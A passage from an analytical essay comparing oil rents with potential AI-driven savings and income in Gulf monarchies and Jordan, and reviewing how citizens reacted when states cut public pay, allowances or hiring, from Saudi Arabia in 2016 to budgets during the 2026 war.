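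Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the late 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled much of the oil, so rulers received too little of the income to use it politically. Including a century or more of earlier data would hide the later effect.

Herb doubts that there is a single average effect. He first objects that Ross's early work measured oil as a share of the economy, which makes poor countries look more dependent on it. Suppose two countries each receive $1,000 of oil rent per person, but the rest of the economy produces $1,000 per person in one and $9,000 in the other. Oil is 50% of the first economy and 10% of the second, although both governments have the same amount per person to share. Herb prefers to measure rent per person, or per citizen where there are many migrants.

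Comparing oil states with other countries that have the same income creates the opposite problem. Oil raises a country's measured income before it has built the schools and hospitals that other rich countries have. Eibl and Hertog point out that this makes its government look worse than a comparison with the same country without oil would.

Herb's deeper objection is that oil works through many mechanisms, some helping democracy and others hindering it, and that their strength varies by country. He cites Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave's study of seven countries that became oil-dependent after the 1973 price rise. Algeria fitted the usual theory, but Ecuador and Nigeria fitted it less well. Herb therefore trusts careful case studies more than worldwide averages, although a case study cannot easily show how common its findings are.

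This dispute matters less for view one than it seems to. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both remained authoritarian, so oil might have had the same effect on democracy in both countries, even though their people lived very differently. Andersen and Ross's point about who controlled the income is more useful because it applies directly to AI.

### How AI income differs from oil income

Rulers received oil money before they decided what to do about government jobs, but AI in a ministry saves money only once the government cuts posts or pay. A ruler who wants those savings therefore has to take income from someone.

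The budget figures given earlier imply that each extra dollar per barrel of oil is worth roughly $950 million a year to Kuwait. Earlier estimates suggested that AI could replace between 12,000 and 119,000 of the government posts held by Kuwaitis. If software cost $10,000 a year per post, removing all 119,000 would save about $6.3 billion a year. An oil price increase of less than $7 a barrel would bring in the same amount without anyone losing a salary. Removing 12,000 posts would save about as much as a 66-cent increase would bring in.

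Sharing oil money also created jobs, because every school that Qaboos opened needed teachers and every new ministry needed clerks. A ruler who wants to calm people in 2030 could still open clinics and expand services, but AI agents could do more of the administrative work. Governments could therefore repeat the generosity in health and schooling that Eibl and Hertog measured while creating fewer jobs.

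Money may also flow in the opposite direction. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare today's AI contracts with the oil concessions that American and British companies held in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Oil companies bought access to a resource the country had, whereas companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models, and present themselves as helping the country develop a resource of its own. Yew and colleagues warn that such a government may be less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests, because the supplier can decide what sovereignty means in practice.

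A ministry that replaced staff with AI would pay part of the salary savings to the supplier, which could raise its price once the ministry no longer had anyone to do the work by hand. Gulf governments kept the oil fields when they took over their oil industries, but a government that took over a foreign AI company's local office might be left without new models, spare chips or engineers. Downloadable models reduce this risk, but a government still needs its own machines to run them.

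AI could also help rulers find their opponents earlier than oil-funded security forces have. Oil pays for police, but Sultan Said of Oman spent three-quarters of his budget on defence and the rebels still had years to organise. AI surveillance might have identified the organisers much sooner. If Eibl and Hertog are right that organised threats make oil rulers share their wealth, a ruler who can stop such movements from forming may never face the pressure that made Oman's government generous. This supports the fear, described under view one, that AI could protect rulers from the people they neglect.

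Oman's history also suggests two limits to that fear. Said's son and British backers removed him, and surveillance of ordinary Omanis would not have protected him from either. Once the government had begun to provide services, it kept providing them after the threat had gone. Better surveillance would therefore be most dangerous for people the state has not yet started to pay, such as graduates waiting for a government job.

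### Could the Gulf live on AI rent?

Gulf governments intend to build AI as well as buy it. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 and American partners announced a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, including one gigawatt for a project with OpenAI. That month Saudi Arabia also launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. If foreign customers pay to use these companies' computers, AI could bring in money from abroad much as oil does.

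Such income would meet three of Beblawi's four conditions for a rentier state fairly well. It would come from abroad, data centres need few workers once built, and state-owned companies would receive much of the money. The remaining condition, that rent must predominate in the economy, is much harder to meet.

Most of what a data centre earns covers its chips, buildings and electricity, and the return its investors could have earned elsewhere. Rent is what the owner earns beyond that because the site has a scarce advantage, which in the Gulf might be cheap energy. Suppose Gulf data centres pay 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than their competitors. Five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 billion kilowatt-hours, so the advantage would be worth about $1.3 billion a year. Kuwait would gain as much if the price of oil rose by $1.40 a barrel.

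The rent could be much larger if other countries ran short of electricity or sites. But the scarcest inputs are the best chips and models, which come mainly from American companies, and the US government controls exports of the chips. Those companies would probably keep most of the profit from that scarcity, much as foreign oil companies kept a large share before the 1970s.

Gulf states might therefore earn more by owning part of the AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI. If AI companies become as profitable as their investors hope, dividends and rising share prices could support a state much as Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund does now, with hardly any work from its citizens. The ruler would then have a windfall without cutting any government jobs. The evidence from oil suggests that a ruler with a large payroll would be more likely to keep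 paying it than to stop, so AI profits could end up funding the salaries of clerks whose work AI had taken over.

Jordan has neither the oil money to buy large shares in AI companies nor the cheap energy to attract many data centres. It is more likely to be a customer, and any savings from automation would have to come out of its own payroll. It could also lose by planning around AI income that never arrives. *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery* found that Brazilian municipalities that heard of an oil discovery but never received the money suffered long-term declines in revenue, investment and public services, compared with places that never expected any.

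## What happened when states withdrew jobs or pay

When oil prices fall, some rulers take back part of what they gave out during the boom. According to view one, they can do this safely once they no longer need their citizens' work, but according to view three, the people who lose out become a danger. Neither Jordan nor any Gulf monarchy seems ever to have dismissed a large share of its citizens from government jobs, so the most extreme version of view one is untested. These states have tried several milder cuts, with very different results.

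### Saudi Arabia's allowances, 2016–2017

In September 2016, after two years of low oil prices, the Saudi cabinet cut ministers' salaries by 20%, suspended annual raises for civil servants and reduced their allowances. The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia cuts ministers' salaries, scraps public sector bonuses* reports that the 160 members of the Shura Council, an appointed advisory assembly, also lost 15% of their allowances for housing, furniture and cars. According to MEED's *Saudi Arabia takes action on public sector wage bill*, the government also froze hiring and told ministries to fill important vacancies with existing staff. The government wanted to reduce public pay from 45% to 40% of its spending.

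According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), most working Saudis were on the public payroll, and many got as much as 30% of their income from allowances. Many had also borrowed against that income. For example, an employee might earn 10,000 riyals a month, including 3,000 in allowances, and pay 3,300 a month on a loan. Losing 2,000 riyals of allowances would raise the loan payment from 33% of income to 41%. Within a week, the central bank told commercial banks to reschedule the loans of customers affected by the cuts.

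Saudi Arabia bans demonstrations, so the opposition appeared mainly online. In April 2017, Saudis using the hashtag "April 21 movement" demanded the return of the benefits, a constitutional monarchy, an end to the planned sale of shares in the state oil company, and more power for the religious police. Security forces lined the streets of central Riyadh that weekend, but no demonstration seems to have happened, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets* (2017).

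On 22 April, the day after the planned protest, King Salman restored all the allowances and bonuses. He also gave soldiers fighting in Yemen two extra months' salary and replaced the civil service minister whose remark about one-hour working days had angered state employees. The cuts had lasted less than seven months. Oman Observer's *Restored perks may avert recession, help economic reforms* (2017) calls this the first time the government had reversed a major austerity measure since its budget crisis began.

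Officials said the state could afford the reversal because the budget had improved. Oil had risen from a low of about $28 a barrel in 2016 to $52, and the deficit had more than halved in the first quarter of 2017. They also hoped that state employees' spending would help the economy recover. But better finances do not explain why the king reversed this measure first, or why he did so that weekend. Public Finance Focus' *Saudi Arabia restores civil service perks* (2017) interprets the decision as an attempt to ease discontent, and the official news agency said it was meant to "comfort" citizens. The king probably had both reasons. If so, he paid to prevent protest before any had taken place, which suggests that he put a high value on avoiding employees' anger (A in view one's inequality).

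The restored pay went to people who already had jobs. Argaam's *These are the Saudi pay cuts that were reversed by royal decree* (2017) lists reversed cuts to annual raises, overtime and at least 21 allowances, but doesn't mention hiring. To jobless Saudis, the threat of protest seemed to have worked. Naharnet's *Calls on Saudi Social Media for Jobless Protest* quotes one who credited the April 21 movement with the return of the benefits and urged others to rally outside government employment offices on 30 April. Another wrote, "we are only looking for jobs".

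Saudi Arabia did not reverse a later cut. In January 2018, the king granted state employees 1,000 riyals a month to help with a new sales tax and higher fuel prices. The government stopped the payment in June 2020, tripled the sales tax a month later, and kept both measures. The pandemic had made gatherings impossible and oil prices had collapsed, so people could see why money was short. The allowance had also been temporary from the start. Criticism had become more dangerous too. By September 2017 there were reports of a wave of detentions, which the government did not clearly acknowledge, according to The New Arab's *Saudis urged to report 'subversive social media activity'*. A Gulf ruler can therefore sometimes make a lasting cut to what all state employees receive, but conditions in 2020 were unusually favourable.

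### Job seekers in Oman and Jordan

Oman's government began cutting costs in 2020, when it had large debts and oil was cheap. It ordered ministries to retire most employees who had served for 30 years, limited new spending, and introduced a 5% sales tax in April 2021. Older employees left with pensions, but young Omanis lost more because the state was hiring too few of each year's graduates and the pandemic had also reduced private hiring.

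On 23 May 2021, job seekers gathered in the port city of Sohar, and protests spread to several other towns over the next few days. Police used tear gas and made arrests at first, but later released detainees and mostly let the protests continue. Within days, Sultan Haitham ordered officials to provide up to 32,000 full-time and part-time jobs that year. About 12,000 were civilian and military government posts. Much of the rest was part-time state work and private jobs for which the government would pay 200 rials of the monthly wage, more than half the private-sector minimum.

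The state promised about a third as many government posts as the lowest count for 2011, either because the protests were smaller or because it had less money. Still, in view three's hypothetical state, a promise of 12,000 posts would undo about 18 months of cuts. The wage support is closer to view four, since it gave outsiders a share of the state's money without adding them to its payroll.

Jordan's job seekers had also lost the prospect of a government job. The government had not announced a cut in early 2019, but it was hiring far fewer people than were joining the waiting list. The loss was worst in towns with few private employers, including some East Bank communities that had long supplied soldiers for the army and staff for the ministries.

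In February 2019, several dozen unemployed people from Aqaba, on the Red Sea, walked more than 300 kilometres to the royal court in Amman. They went there instead of to parliament or a ministry, evidently because they saw the king as the person who could give them work. After they camped outside, court officials promised them jobs. Groups from other towns then set out for the court too, and some marchers turned down private-sector jobs and held out for posts with the state or the army.

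Giving in to a small group is cheap, but it encourages others to march. At 2025 pay, jobs for 50 marchers would cost about 312,000 dinars a year. If ten towns each sent 200 people and all got jobs, it would cost 12.5 million a year. Even that is tiny compared with Jordan's government payroll, so the marches did not threaten the king's finances or his throne. But they showed that people the state had never employed could make it respond, even though scattered job seekers are supposed to be easy to ignore.

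### A guarantee that ended without an announcement

A cut that nobody resists may never make the news, so a list of famous protests would make cuts look more dangerous than they are. The largest quiet cut in the Gulf is the slow end of the job guarantee in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, which Hertog described in 2023. Government payrolls did not grow as fast as the number of young citizens, though neither government abolished the guarantee.

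New graduates lost out, a different group each year. Most looked for private work, waited, or lived on a relative's salary. Both governments responded with quotas for private firms, unemployment benefits and wage support. From 2018, Bahrain also paid thousands of public employees to retire early. The Saudi guarantee declined unevenly, with the government hiring 299,000 people in 2012 alone. No protest movement forced either state to restore its guarantee.

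The lack of protest is the best evidence for view one, but it has other explanations. In Saudi Arabia, official unemployment among citizens fell from almost 13% in 2017 to about 7% at the end of 2024, which means many people who did not get a government job found other work. In Bahrain, unfair access to state jobs was among the grievances of the Shiite majority in the 2011 uprising, which the government crushed with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. Bahrainis who did not protest afterwards may have been afraid rather than content.

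Jordan seems to be following the same path. Al Majalla's *Jordan's reform drive needs to be better understood* describes an "unannounced rewriting of Jordan's social contract", in which people used to getting state jobs must find work in the market. It warns that the state cannot dismantle the old arrangement without explaining what will replace it. The Gulf experience suggests, however, that such changes may meet so little resistance partly because governments say little about them.

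### Jordan's price and tax protests

Jordan's two best-known protest waves are weaker evidence about the effect of withdrawing jobs, because prices and taxes set them off. In April 1989, when the dinar was worth roughly half what it had been a year earlier, the government raised the price of fuel and other goods under an agreement with the IMF. Everyone's money bought less, including the salaries of soldiers and civil servants. Riots began in the southern town of Maan and spread to other East Bank towns, and several people died. King Hussein replaced his prime minister and in November held the first general election since 1967.

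In 2018, Jordan's government proposed extending income tax to more people by lowering the threshold for a single person from 12,000 dinars a year to 8,000. Trade unions and professional associations called a general strike on 30 May, and the crowds grew after fuel prices rose. King Abdullah cancelled the fuel increase, the prime minister resigned, and his successor withdrew the bill. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE then promised $2.5 billion in support. Parliament passed a milder tax law later that year.

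These protests show that a sudden loss shared by the whole country can bring down a Jordanian government within days, and that the monarchy can offer concessions other than jobs, such as the election it offered in 1989. The protests don't show how Jordanians would react if ministries stopped hiring clerks. The 2018 tax bill threatened better-paid professionals more than typical government employees, whose average salary even in 2025, about 6,240 dinars a year, was below the bill's proposed tax threshold. The 1989 riots are a closer comparison, because inflation cut the real value of public salaries in towns that depended on them.

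Both episodes are more relevant to view four. Hertog's plan for Kuwait would raise energy prices to pay for a citizen income. In Jordan, a government that raised prices first could face a crisis before any payments arrived.

### Which cuts people resist

The table compares the cuts to jobs and pay. It includes Kuwait's dismissal of foreign teachers, described under view two, but leaves out the price and tax protests.

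| Cut | How people learned of it | Who lost | Ruler's response | Similar use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi allowances, 2016 | One announcement, then smaller pay packets | Most working Saudis | Restored everything within seven months | Paying clerks less because software does part of their work |
| Saudi cost-of-living payment, 2020 | One announcement during a pandemic | State employees | Kept the cut | The same, during a crisis that affects everyone |
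| Saudi and Bahraini job guarantee | Gradually, with no announcement | New graduates each year | Quotas, benefits and wage support | Leaving posts empty as clerks retire |
| Omani hiring, before May 2021 | Gradually, until protests began | Young job seekers | Up to 32,000 jobs, many part-time or private | Several years of leaving posts empty |
| Jordanian hiring, before 2019 | Gradually, on a waiting list | Job seekers, especially outside Amman | Jobs for some marchers | Closing off state jobs in towns with few other employers |
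| Kuwaiti schools, 2026 | One announcement | 7,019 foreign teachers | Kept the cut | Replacing foreign clerks first |

How quickly a state withdraws jobs or pay matters partly because sudden cuts help people act together. When a government cuts everyone's pay on the same day, each employee knows that hundreds of thousands of others are angry too, and they can agree on a date to protest. Graduates who miss out on jobs one by one have no shared event to organize around.

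In view three's hypothetical state, cutting every employee's pay by 32 dinars a month, or 2%, would save as much as leaving 8,000 posts empty. The pay cut would take little from each employee but give all of them the same grievance. Leaving the posts empty would deny 8,000 graduates a career in government, yet it would look safer to the ruler in the first year. In Oman, disappointment had built up for years, and only a few days of protest made it urgent.

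A ruler using AI would therefore probably leave posts empty before cutting pay, and replace foreigners before citizens. View one is right that rulers can get away with this for years. View three is right that the savings are not secure, because the ruler may have to spend some of them on concessions to protesters. But every ruler in these cases stayed in power, and most concessions were affordable. It is unclear what would happen if a government could not afford them, or if it replaced so many employees that they and their families had no salary left to protect.

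### Public pay during the 2026 war

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, under way by early March 2026, has severely strained Gulf budgets. The World Bank reported in April that Iranian attacks and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had stopped all of Kuwait's oil exports. It forecast that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 6.4% in 2026, assuming three months of shipping constraints. By October, the Gulf as a whole faced a contraction nearly as bad as that of the pandemic, according to *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock* (Sergie, 2026). Oman was the exception, which Sergie credits to its earlier economic reforms, but its main ports also lie outside the strait.

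Kuwait ended its fiscal year on 31 March with a deficit of $23.09 billion and revenue 9.7% below forecast, according to Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says*. The war can explain only part of this, because it affected little more than the last month of the year. The war's full effect falls in the 2026/27 budget, which the government drafted before the fighting. That budget assumed 12.8 billion dinars of oil revenue, so each quarter without exports would cost about 3.2 billion, before any gain from higher prices on later sales. Even the highest earlier estimate of what AI could save on staff, under 2 billion dinars a year, is less than the loss from one such quarter.

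The government has borrowed instead. Mashreq's *Global Digest Kuwait* (2026), a bank's summary of the press, reports that it raised more than $7 billion in one week in the summer. *Gulf States Tighten Their Belts* (Abdallah, 2026) says any cuts may start with projects rather than salaries. Gulf governments also considered reducing investments abroad. Dawn's *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026) cites an official who told the Financial Times that the governments of three of the four largest Gulf economies discussed the strain on their budgets together in March.

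Kuwait has made some small staff cuts during the war. In July the public works minister sent an unspecified number of employees into retirement, according to Arab Times' *Public Works refers employees for retirement as part of the reform plan* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait's Education Ministry cuts 232 administrative posts* (2026) reports that the ministry cut the posts in a reorganisation on 11 November. Even if Kuwaitis held all 232, the cut would affect only one in every 1,700 government jobs held by citizens. But the state also nominated thousands of people for government jobs in October and November.

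Qatar has gone further. By late August it had cut some departments' budgets by up to 30% and foreign aid by about 85%, Abdallah reported. No other state in the region had taken similar decisions by then, according to the Arabic version of Abdallah's article. It is unclear whether the departmental cuts reached citizens' salaries. Damage to Qatar's gas facilities at Ras Laffan had helped to reduce government revenue by 23.5% in the first quarter, compared with a year earlier, and the deficit had grown from 500 million riyals to 10.3 billion. The Carnegie Endowment observed in April that the war had reinforced the state's already strict control of public life, so calm in Qatar would not prove that people accept the cuts.

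Bahrain is the least able to keep paying. Alexander (2026), in *Iran war fiscal impact model*, put its debt at around 150% of GDP in March, and on 5 November MEED's *Bahrain creaks under the strain of war* (2026) reported that the country might again need money from its richer neighbours. They helped in 2011 and 2018. As long as they keep helping, Bahrain's rulers can avoid testing how citizens would react to a deep cut in public pay.

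None of the six monarchies appears to have announced a general freeze on citizens' pay or hiring by early December 2026. Early in the war, RANE's *Gulf Arab states shaken by Iran war plan economic pivot* (2026) predicted that some governments might add public jobs to give citizens reliable work. This restraint is evidence against a simple version of view one, because war gives a ruler who wants to stop paying a very good excuse. But a ruler also needs soldiers and public calm most during a war, so the governments may become less cautious about cuts when it ends.

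Jordan lost no oil exports, but higher energy costs and weaker trade put pressure on its budget too. In May, UN Women warned that governments in Jordan and five other countries might freeze hiring and let inflation reduce the value of public pay. On 8 June, Prime Minister Jafar Hassan ordered a plan to cut ministries' operating expenses by 15% in 2027 (Tamimi, *رئيس الوزراء يوجه بإعداد خطة لتخفيض النفقات التشغيلية بنسبة 15% في 2027*, 2026). Six days later, Jo24 reported budget instructions that combined lower operating costs with a pay rise (*تعميم موازنة 2027.. خفض النفقات التشغيلية وسقوف أولية للوزارات وتوسيع التحول الرقمي*, 2026).

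The rise is 30 dinars a month for public employees, soldiers and pensioners who receive less than 600 dinars, on top of their usual annual increases, according to Ammon News' *Government issues 2027 Budget Circular, including JD30 pay rise* (2026). For someone earning the average government salary of about 520 dinars, that is almost 6%, compared with expected inflation of 2.3%. Ministries are to save on fuel, electricity, stationery and travel instead. They may hire only for vacant and newly approved posts, so they can still replace everyone who leaves. The same instructions set aside money for AI tools. If those tools let ministries leave more posts vacant, people waiting for a government job will be less likely to get one, even though current employees received a raise.
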